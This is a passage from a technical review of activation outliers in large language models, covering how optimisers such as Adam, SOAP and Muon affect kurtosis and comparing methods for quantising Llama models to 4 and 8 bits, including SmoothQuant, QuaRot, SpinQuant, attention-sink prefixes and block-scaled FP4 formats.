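Here $\text{Kurt}$ is the paper's version of kurtosis, which equals 1 when all dimensions are equally large. The right-hand side depends only on the lengths of the hidden states and the angles between them, so a rotation cannot change it. On the left, the first term measures how unequal the dimensions are, and the second measures how strongly different dimensions vary together. A rotation can therefore increase one term only by decreasing the other.

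If every token has nearly the same hidden state, the right-hand side is large, so the model must have outlier dimensions, correlated dimensions or both. An optimiser whose updates don't depend on the choice of axes may replace outliers with correlations while leaving the hidden states just as similar to each other. That would still help quantisation, which works on one number at a time, but it wouldn't help cosine similarity, because rotating the hidden states doesn't change it.

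The identity may also explain why architecture affects outliers. In models trained with Adam, He and colleagues found the most extreme outliers in layers where the tokens' hidden states were most alike. Their Outlier Protected block removes the usual normalisation layers, scales down each block's output, and normalises only queries and keys. A model with 1.2 billion parameters using this block matched the perplexity of one using the standard block, 13.9, and its kurtosis was up to four orders of magnitude lower in some layers.

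They also tested SOAP, an optimiser that runs Adam in rotated coordinates. Unlike OrthoAdam's random rotation, SOAP's comes from the gradients themselves and changes during training. These are their results for models with 125 million parameters, trained at the same maximum learning rate:

| Architecture | Kurtosis: AdamW | Kurtosis: SOAP | Perplexity: AdamW | Perplexity: SOAP | 8-bit perplexity: AdamW | 8-bit perplexity: SOAP |
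|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 61.4 | 5.1 | 15.40 | 14.80 | 59.0 | 16.43 |
| Gated attention | 28.8 | 16.7 | 14.99 | 14.65 | 17.04 | 15.64 |
| Outlier Protected | 12.0 | 1.2 | 14.96 | 14.71 | 15.60 | 14.87 |

AdamW is the usual version of Adam, with a separate weight decay step. SOAP reduced kurtosis and improved perplexity in all three architectures. The kurtosis of 1.2 in the last row means the dimensions are almost equally large, but the table does not show how correlated they are.

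Adam's settings also affect outliers. A larger $\epsilon$ weakens the division by each parameter's gradient history. Raising it a thousandfold kept kurtosis below 10 in a standard 7-billion-parameter model, but made training much slower. He and colleagues also found fewer outliers at lower learning rates, but activations do not always grow with the learning rate. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained by Sun and colleagues (2026), the largest activation was 1,447 at a learning rate of 0.000075, 3,818 at 0.0003 and 2,723 at 0.0012.

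### Muon and outlier-safe pre-training

Muon is an optimiser that updates each weight matrix as a whole. It decomposes the running average of the gradient into $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, and sets these all to 1, so the step is $UV^\top$. If a rotation $R$ changes the gradient to $RU\Sigma V^\top$, the step becomes $RUV^\top$, which is the same step in rotated coordinates. Muon's updates therefore don't favour any coordinate axis.

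Several developers have adopted Muon for large models. According to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), Moonshot AI pre-trained its trillion-parameter Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 as models trained with Muon. But Adam usually still trains the embeddings.

That exception turns out to matter. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, combined Muon with a single normalisation factor per layer and a learned matrix next to the embeddings and another next to the unembedding, which spread any outliers that Adam creates there. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens:

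| Optimiser | Single normalisation factor | Embedding projection | Excess kurtosis | Average score on ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | No | No | 1,818.56 | 41.5 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | No | No | 1,575.12 | 41.5 |
| Muon throughout | No | No | 361.35 | 41.0 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | Yes | No | 66.69 | 41.8 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | No | Yes | 703.23 | 40.0 |
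| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | Yes | Yes | 0.04 | 41.4 |

Switching to Muon in the usual way lowered excess kurtosis by only 13 per cent. If larger models behave similarly, pre-training with Muon does not guarantee that a released model is free of outliers. Only all three changes together removed the outliers, and they barely lowered the average score.

Park and colleagues then trained the full combination on 1 trillion tokens, and kurtosis stayed low throughout. With weights and activations rounded to 4 bits, this model scored 35.7 on the ten tests, compared with 26.5 for a counterpart trained with Adam. Training took about 2 per cent longer.

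The model still had attention sinks, but none of its activations was more than six standard deviations from the mean. The large query and key values in its sink heads were spread over many dimensions, whereas in the Adam model they were concentrated in a few. So the model kept at least part of what Adam puts into single dimensions, but spread it out. Many moderate values can together raise a sink's attention score as effectively as one extreme value.

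### Optimiser or normalisation factor?

Park and colleagues did not train a model that combined Adam with their two architectural changes, so their table cannot isolate Muon's contribution. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) raises the same concern. Comparing their results with the other studies helps, but only figures in the same row are comparable because each study measures kurtosis differently.

| Study | Adam, factor per dimension | Adam, single factor | Other optimiser, factor per dimension | Other optimiser, single factor |
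|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaul and colleagues (OrthoAdam, softmax-1) | 230 | 140 | 381 | 3.0 |
| Park and colleagues (Muon) | 1,819 | | 1,575 | 66.7 |
| He and colleagues (SOAP) | 61.4 | | 5.1 | |

In the experiment by Kaul and colleagues, neither change alone removed the outliers. With Adam, using a single factor left kurtosis at more than half its former value, and OrthoAdam with separate factors did worse than Adam. This weakens their claim that Adam-like optimisers are the main cause. A learned factor for each dimension also lets the model favour the axes, and either the optimiser or these factors can evidently sustain outliers.

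SOAP is the exception, since it nearly removed outliers from a standard model with separate factors. The reason may be its learned rotation, the smaller model or the different measure of kurtosis. Nobody has compared SOAP, OrthoAdam and Muon in the same architecture with the same measure.

Two of the studies also differ on whether outliers can be eliminated while attention sinks remain. Kaul and colleagues still found a kurtosis of 323 when they combined OrthoAdam and a single factor with the standard softmax, compared with 3.0 when they used softmax-1. Park and colleagues eliminated the outliers while keeping the standard softmax and the sinks. Their result agrees with those from models trained with changed normalisation, but it does not explain why the first token's outlier persisted under OrthoAdam.

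### How Adam sustains a large dimension

That Adam depends on the axes doesn't explain why it lets a few dimensions grow so large. McClendon and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Let $w$ be the weights that write to one dimension and $g_w$ their gradient. The loss makes these weights grow at a relative rate of

$$G = -\frac{\langle w, g_w\rangle}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

while weight decay shrinks them at a rate $\lambda$. The dimension grows if $G$ exceeds $\lambda$.

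In Pythia, $\lambda$ was 0.01, but $G$ was only about 0.0001 for the large dimensions, so by this measure they should have shrunk. But Adam divides each gradient by its usual size, which greatly amplifies a small but steady gradient. After this division, $G$ was above 0.01 for the large dimensions and near zero for random ones. Some large dimensions later collapsed despite similar values of $G$, so the calculation does not explain which ones survive.

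Weight decay also limits the size of the outliers. In the researchers' own 51-million-parameter model, the peak was roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, so quadrupling the weight decay $\lambda$ halved it.

### Fewer outliers, larger rounding errors

Removing outliers does not always make a model easier to quantise. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models with six optimisers until they reached the same loss, then rounded weights and activations to 4 bits. Models trained with Muon had the lowest ratio of largest to median activation, and those trained with Shampoo, the optimiser from which SOAP takes its rotation, had the highest. Yet at 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy on three tests after rounding was 63.9 per cent with Shampoo, 62.5 with AdamW and 47.8 with Muon.

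They explain this by splitting the error at each layer into the error added by that layer's own rounding and the error inherited from earlier layers. Outliers mainly affect the added error, but the inherited error was much larger, and the linear layers of the Muon-trained model amplified it most.

This contradicts He and colleagues, who found that kurtosis predicted the loss from 8-bit rounding well and that rotated optimisers such as Shampoo reduced outliers. The architecture may explain much of the difference. Vlassis and colleagues used the design of OLMo 2, which normalises each block's output, and Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B. If outliers were already mild under AdamW, a better optimiser could do little to reduce them, and most of the error could come from other sources. Vlassis and colleagues also measured the ratio only near the output, whereas He and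 colleagues averaged over all layers.

The choice of optimiser affects outliers much less in fine-tuning than in pre-training. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Adam and Muon for fine-tuning on eight tasks. Muon gave lower activation kurtosis on four, slightly higher on two and about the same on two, and all the differences were small.

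## Quantising Llama models to four bits despite outliers

A different optimiser helps only people who train a model from scratch. Most people who want a smaller or faster Llama start from Meta's released weights, which already produce outliers. They can rescale the affected dimensions, rotate the hidden states, or exclude the spike tokens from quantisation. Recent graphics processors also support number formats with a separate scale for every small block of values.

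Rounding to 4 bits is much harder than rounding to 8, because the grid has only 15 integers, from −7 to 7, instead of 255. If the largest magnitude in a token's hidden state is 60, neighbouring points on the 4-bit grid are 8.6 apart, and every value with magnitude below about 4.3 becomes zero. Researchers write W4A4KV4 for a model with 4-bit weights, activations and cached keys and values, and W8A8 for one with 8-bit weights and activations.

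### Moving size from activations to weights

*SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) shifts part of the difficulty of rounding from activations to weights, which are usually easier to round. Outlier features caused the difficulty in the OPT models it studied. Giving each dimension its own scale kept OPT-66B's average accuracy on four tests at 69.4 per cent, against 69.5 in full precision, while giving each token its own scale reduced it to 32.9.

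A separate scale for each dimension rules out fast integer multiplication, however. SmoothQuant gets round this by dividing each dimension of the activations by a factor $s_j$ and multiplying the matching row of weights by the same factor:

$$XW = \big(X\,\text{diag}(s)^{-1}\big)\big(\text{diag}(s)\,W\big), \qquad s_j = \frac{\max|X_j|^{\alpha}}{\max|W_j|^{1-\alpha}}$$

Here $X_j$ is dimension $j$ of the activations over a set of sample texts, and $W_j$ is the row of weights that multiplies it. The setting $\alpha$ controls how much of the size moves. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the largest activation and the largest weight in each dimension become equal. For example:

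| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest activation | 60 | 0.6 |
| Largest weight | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Factor $s_j$ | 10 | 1 |
| Largest activation after scaling | 6 | 0.6 |
| Largest weight after scaling | 6 | 0.6 |

The product for a token with these values is 36.36 before and after scaling. On an 8-bit grid, the activation of 0.6 rounds to 0.47 before scaling and 0.61 after, but the weights now differ by a factor of 10. At $\alpha = 1$, both activations would become 1 and the weights would become 36 and 0.36, so the whole hundredfold difference would move into the weights.

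OPT-175B has a WikiText perplexity of 10.99 in full precision. Plain 8-bit rounding raised it to 93,080, while SmoothQuant with one fixed scale per matrix kept it at 11.17. On Llama 2 7B, SmoothQuant with a scale for each token had a perplexity of 5.52, compared with 5.47 in full precision.

The division adds no work at run time when it can be merged into the learned factors of the preceding normalisation. In a test on OPT-30B, SmoothQuant reduced the time to process a batch of texts from 343 to 228 milliseconds. Mixed-precision decomposition, which keeps the outliers in 16 bits, increased the time to 388 milliseconds.

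Four bits are too few for this method. In the example, the smoothed values would lie on a grid with points 0.86 apart, so 0.6 would be rounded to 0.86 in both the weights and the activations. *DFRot* (2024) objects more generally that scaling only transfers outliers to the weights, and that no good balance exists when the outliers are very large.

### Spreading outliers with a rotation

Rotating the residual stream leaves a model's predictions unchanged as long as the weights rotate too. Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, used this to spread outliers over all dimensions. For any matrix $Q$ with $QQ^\top = I$,

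$$(XQ)(Q^\top W) = X(QQ^\top)W = XW$$

The product is the same, but the processor now rounds $XQ$ and $Q^\top W$ instead of $X$ and $W$. QuaRot uses a Hadamard matrix with randomly flipped signs, in which every entry is $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$. With 4,096 dimensions, a value of 2,557 in one dimension becomes 4,096 entries, each with a magnitude of about $2557/64 \approx 40$. An ordinary random rotation spreads the value less evenly, so the largest entry would be about 150. At 4 bits, Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 6.10 with Hadamard matrices and 7.45 with ordinary random rotations.

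The benefit of rotation is clearest for an outlier feature. Suppose one dimension holds 60 and the other 4,095 hold random values of about 1. Without rotation, the points of the 4-bit grid are 8.6 apart, so the others all round to zero. After a Hadamard rotation, the largest entry is about 4.6 and the points are about 0.7 apart, which preserves much of the information.

QuaRot merges $Q$ into the weights beforehand, so most of the rotation adds no computation at run time. But $Q$ does not rotate the vectors that feed the output matrices inside the attention and feed-forward blocks. QuaRot rotates these while the model runs, using a fast algorithm that needs about $d\log_2 d$ operations instead of $d^2$. It also applies the same Hadamard matrix $H$ to queries and keys after the position encoding. This makes the cached keys easier to round and leaves the attention scores unchanged, because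 $(qH)\cdot(kH) = q\cdot k$.

### Learning the rotation

Some rotations work much better than others. In *SpinQuant*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried 100 random rotations on Llama 2 7B with 4-bit weights and activations. Average accuracy differed by 13 points between the best and worst rotations, and by 6 points among random Hadamard matrices.

They therefore trained two kinds of rotation, one for the residual stream and one for the value vectors of each head, while keeping the model's weights fixed. Training minimises the prediction loss of the rounded model. An ordinary gradient step would turn a rotation $R$ into a matrix that is no longer a rotation, so they used

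$$R' = \left(I-\tfrac{\eta}{2}Y\right)^{-1}\left(I+\tfrac{\eta}{2}Y\right)R$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $Y$, computed from the gradient, satisfies $Y^\top = -Y$. This condition guarantees that $R'$ is again a rotation. A hundred steps took 30 minutes for Llama 3 8B and 3.5 hours for Llama 2 70B.

The table gives WikiText perplexity at W4A4KV4. The QuaRot column comes from Ashkboos and colleagues, and the SmoothQuant and SpinQuant columns come from Liu, Zhao and colleagues.

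| Model | Full precision | SmoothQuant | QuaRot | SpinQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.5 | about 700 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.9 | 56.6 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3 | 10.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.1 | about 2,000 | 8.2 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.9 | | 6.7 | 5.5 |

Both rotation methods round the weights with GPTQ, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each rounding error. GPTQ accounts for only part of their lead over SmoothQuant, because QuaRot still reached 8.37 on Llama 2 7B with simple rounding.

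Learned rotations help Llama 3 more than Llama 2 and make no visible difference on Llama 2 70B. The size of the gain on Llama 3 70B is uncertain, because when Liu, Zhao and colleagues ran QuaRot themselves, they got a perplexity of 20.2, three times the figure Ashkboos and colleagues report. SpinQuant learns its rotations from WikiText, so perplexity on other WikiText passages may make it look better than it is.

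Accuracy on eight reasoning tests is a better check. Llama 3 8B scored 69.6 in full precision, 63.3 with QuaRot and 65.5 with SpinQuant, so 4-bit rounding still lowers the score by 4.1 points with the better method. With SpinQuant, Llama 2 7B lost 2.9 points and Llama 2 70B lost 1.7.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues also report that learned rotations beat random ones by up to 16.2 points on Mistral-7B. The 16.2-point gap probably comes from a copying error, because both scores they list for random rotations are identical to those of a simpler SpinQuant variant. On the two Llama 3 models in the same comparison, learning the rotation added 1.6 to 2.2 points.

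The simpler variant omits all rotations at run time. With 8-bit activations, it does almost as well as the full method on Llama 3 8B, with a perplexity of 6.7 instead of 6.5. With 4-bit activations, its perplexity is 18.6, compared with 7.3 for the full method, so rotating the residual stream alone is not enough.

The run-time rotations add fairly little time. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations on a laptop processor, they increased SpinQuant's time per token from 58.9 to 63.9 milliseconds, compared with 177 for the 16-bit model. Ashkboos and colleagues put the overhead at no more than 7 per cent of a 4-bit layer's time. Their timings support this for the feed-forward matrices, but the rotation adds 19 per cent for a matrix the size of Llama 2 13B's attention output matrix.

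QuaRot processed prompts about twice as fast as the 16-bit version in one layer of Llama 2 7B, and up to 3.3 times as fast in Llama 2 70B. A 4-bit cache saves memory but is slower when the processor handles only a few texts at once. For one text, reading the cache took 1.16 milliseconds instead of 0.71.

### Why spike tokens need a different remedy

A rotation helps much less with a spike token. In Llama 2 7B, the first token's massive activations average 2,557 and −1,507. Rotating them gives half the entries a magnitude of about 63.5 and the other half about 16.4. The points of the 4-bit grid are then 9.1 apart, while the ordinary values contribute less than 1 to most entries, so rounding still erases them. Normalising the vector first does not change this, because it scales all these numbers equally.

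Losing the ordinary values at a spike token does little harm, because the token acts mostly as a constant. Quantisation does more harm if it makes that constant inaccurate, or if the token's huge values set the scale for all the other tokens.

Son, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Prefixing Attention Sinks can Mitigate Activation Outliers for Large Language Model Quantization*, provide a useful comparison of the two kinds of outlier. These are their WikiText perplexities at W8A8:

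| Treatment of the activations | Llama 2 7B | OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 5.47 | 10.86 |
| One fixed scale per matrix | 9,250 | 11.45 |
| One fixed scale, with SmoothQuant | 15,440 | 10.85 |
| One fixed scale, with a prefix | 5.98 | 11.00 |
| One scale per token | 5.47 | 11.20 |

In OPT-6.7B, smoothing the dimensions removes all of the loss, while using a separate scale for each token removes less than half of it. In Llama 2 7B, a separate scale for each token is enough at 8 bits, and smoothing makes the results worse.

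This is what one would expect if outlier features cause most of the loss in OPT and massive activations cause most of it in Llama 2. SmoothQuant divides a dimension by the same factor at every token. Suppose a dimension holds 1,000 at one token and 1 at the rest, and its largest weight is 1. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the factor is 31.6. The largest value is still 31.6 after scaling, while the other tokens' values in that dimension drop to 0.03 and the matching weights grow 31.6-fold. Using a separate quantisation scale for each token avoids these problems by limiting the large value's effect to its own token, but it cannot limit the effect of an outlier feature in this way because the feature is large at most tokens.

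Quantising a Llama model to 4 bits requires both a separate scale for each token to contain its massive activations and a rotation to spread out its outlier features.

### Keeping spike tokens out of the rounding

Later tokens use a spike token only through its keys and values. If these are already in the cache, the quantised model never has to process the token itself. Son and colleagues exploit this by placing a few fixed tokens before every text, which they choose as follows:

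1. They take a 512-token text and try every token in the vocabulary as a prefix, measuring the squared rounding error over the text.
2. They keep the best token if it at least halves the error, then search for another.
3. They train the cached keys and values of the chosen tokens, with the model's weights fixed, to reduce the prediction loss and the rounding error together.

The prefix becomes the attention sink, and the text's own tokens no longer develop massive activations. In Llama 2 7B, the largest value entering the last layer fell from 2,461 to 26, while the median stayed at about 0.2. With one scale per matrix, recomputed for each input, the search alone recovered 8.8 of the 9.7 accuracy points that the full method recovered on Llama 3 8B.

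The search took 12 hours on four graphics processors for Llama 3 8B and under 3 hours for Llama 2 7B, which has a much smaller vocabulary. The prefix adds less than 0.5 per cent to the time per token.

At 8 bits, a single fixed scale with the prefix made Llama 3 8B only about 6 per cent faster than a scale per token without it, taking 48.9 milliseconds per token instead of 51.8. That gain is too small to justify the increase in perplexity from 6.22 to 7.41. *PrefixQuant* (2024) builds its prefix from the tokens that most often carry outliers. It reports a perplexity 1.20 lower than the method of Son and colleagues on the same model at 8 bits, which would remove nearly all of the increase.

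*IntactKV* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) leaves the token as it is and protects its keys and values. It runs the full-precision model once on the beginning-of-text token, stores the resulting keys and values, and loads them into the quantised model's cache. Most heads attend strongly to that token, so an error in its key or value affects nearly every later token. The stored keys and values can stay at full precision when only the weights or the rest of the cache are in low precision. For W4A4KV4, *IntactKV* rounds them as well, to avoid extra work at run time. This does little harm, because the stored values are unusually even in size and contain no errors from earlier layers.

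Llama 3 8B allows a direct comparison at W4A4KV4:

| Method | WikiText perplexity | Cost at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 6.1 | |
| QuaRot | 8.2 | Several Hadamard rotations per layer |
| QuaRot, first token's keys and values from the full model | 7.5 | None beyond QuaRot |
| QuaRot with a searched prefix | 7.4 | A few more cached tokens |
| QuaRot with a scale for every 128 values | 7.4 | More scales and a more complex multiplication |
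| SpinQuant | 7.3 | Fewer Hadamard rotations than QuaRot |

Each addition or alternative to QuaRot removes between a third and a little under half of the perplexity increase that QuaRot leaves. Storing the first token's keys and values takes a single run of the full model and works almost as well as a search that takes many hours. The prefix and the stored keys and values reduce errors at spike tokens, whereas a learned rotation mainly improves the other tokens, so the gains may partly add up.

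### A scale for every small block

Smaller groups confine an outlier's effect to fewer neighbours. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes NVIDIA's NVFP4 format, which uses blocks of only 16 values. Each value is a 4-bit floating-point number with a magnitude of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. Each block has an 8-bit scale that maps its largest value to 6, and the whole matrix also has a 32-bit scale. The block scales bring the storage to about 4.5 bits per value.

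An outlier of 60 gives its block a scale of 10, so any value in that block with a magnitude below 2.5 becomes zero. In a 4,096-dimensional hidden state, the outlier affects the 15 other values in its block but not the remaining 255 blocks. The alternative MXFP4 format uses blocks of 32 and needs only 4.25 bits per value, but its scales must be powers of two, so they often fit a block badly.

Block scales change which rotations are useful. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) compares average accuracy for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, with weights and activations in 4 bits:

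| Method | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rounding | 69.3% | |
| QuaRot, rotation across all dimensions | 62.9% | |
| Simple rounding, rotation within each block | 70.5% | |
| GPTQ | 70.6% | 75.7% |
| GPTQ, rotation within each block | 73.7% | 75.8% |
| WUSH, a transformation fitted to the data | 74.4% | 76.1% |

The rotation that makes 4-bit integers usable lowers the score by more than 6 points in MXFP4. A likely reason is that it spreads each outlier from its own block into all the others, and MXFP4's scales are too coarse to absorb the increase. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* reports that the loss almost disappears in NVFP4, which has finer scales. The three NVFP4 results are too close to rank the methods with confidence.

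Block scales do not eliminate the loss. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) tested the same model and found that every 4-bit format noticeably reduced accuracy, NVFP4 the least.

Some newer methods combine rotation with mixed precision. *PLoQ* (2026) describes one, ResQ, that uses sample texts to find the one-eighth of directions with the largest activations, then stores these in 8 bits and the rest in 4. PLoQ fixes 224 directions in advance and adds up to 32 computed from each prompt, on the view that the important directions depend partly on the text.

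Many papers simulate 4-bit arithmetic on ordinary hardware, which could hide errors or overhead. *DualQuant* (2026) checked this for 4-bit integers with a scale for every 64 values. Perplexity was 6.74 with real 4-bit multiplication and 6.73 in simulation. Rounding the activations took 4.3 to 6.1 per cent of processor time on Llama 3.1 8B. The embeddings, output matrix and normalisation layers stayed in 16 bits.

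Eight-bit quantisation remains common in practice. Fayyaz's *Understanding W8A8 INT8 LLM quantization* (2026), a guide from the software company Red Hat, recommends SmoothQuant, a method from 2022, with GPTQ for quantising Llama 3.1 8B to eight bits using the open-source tool llm-compressor. It reports a memory saving of 46 per cent with no loss of accuracy.

### Training in eight or four bits

Training in low precision is harder because it involves rounding gradients as well as weights and activations, and errors can build up over many thousands of steps. *TWEO* (Liang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) prevents outliers by adding a term to the training loss that penalises extreme activations. This reduced the largest activation from over 10,000 to under 20.

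With this term, training in 8-bit floating point matched 16-bit training and processed 36 per cent more data per second, while standard 8-bit training collapsed. The finished models also worked with W8A8 using one fixed scale per matrix, the setting in which Llama 2 7B fails badly.

Liang and colleagues attribute extreme outliers to nearly parallel weight vectors and conclude that the training data do not cause the outliers. Their explanation fits the aligned rows found in the feed-forward blocks that create massive activations, but their conclusion about the data does not follow, because those rows become aligned through training on data.

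For 4-bit training, NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) keeps the outliers but limits the damage from rounding. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* lists three parts of the recipe:

- A random Hadamard rotation spreads outliers before the processor computes the gradients of the weights.
- Weights share a scale within squares of 16 by 16. The backward pass uses the transposed matrix, and a square block keeps the same scale in both directions.
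- Gradients round up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct. A value of 0.3, between the grid points 0 and 0.5, becomes 0.5 in 60 per cent of cases. Always rounding to the nearest point would introduce a consistent bias.

*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) measured how much these parts and its own addition, HCP, matter in models trained from scratch.

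| Training method | Final loss | Gap to 16-bit training |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's recipe | 2.189 | 0.94% |
| With HCP | 2.181 | 0.59% |
| With HCP, without random rounding | 2.183 | 0.66% |
| With HCP, without the Hadamard rotation | 2.185 | 0.73% |
| With HCP, without square blocks | 2.185 | 0.75% |

The gaps imply a 16-bit loss of about 2.169, so perplexity is about 2 per cent higher than at 16 bits with NVIDIA's recipe and 1.3 per cent higher with HCP. No single part of the recipe is decisive, and differences of 0.002 could be due to chance. The models in this study had at most 7 billion parameters. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), which compares recipes on medium-sized models, likewise leaves open whether its conclusions hold for larger production runs or for post-training.
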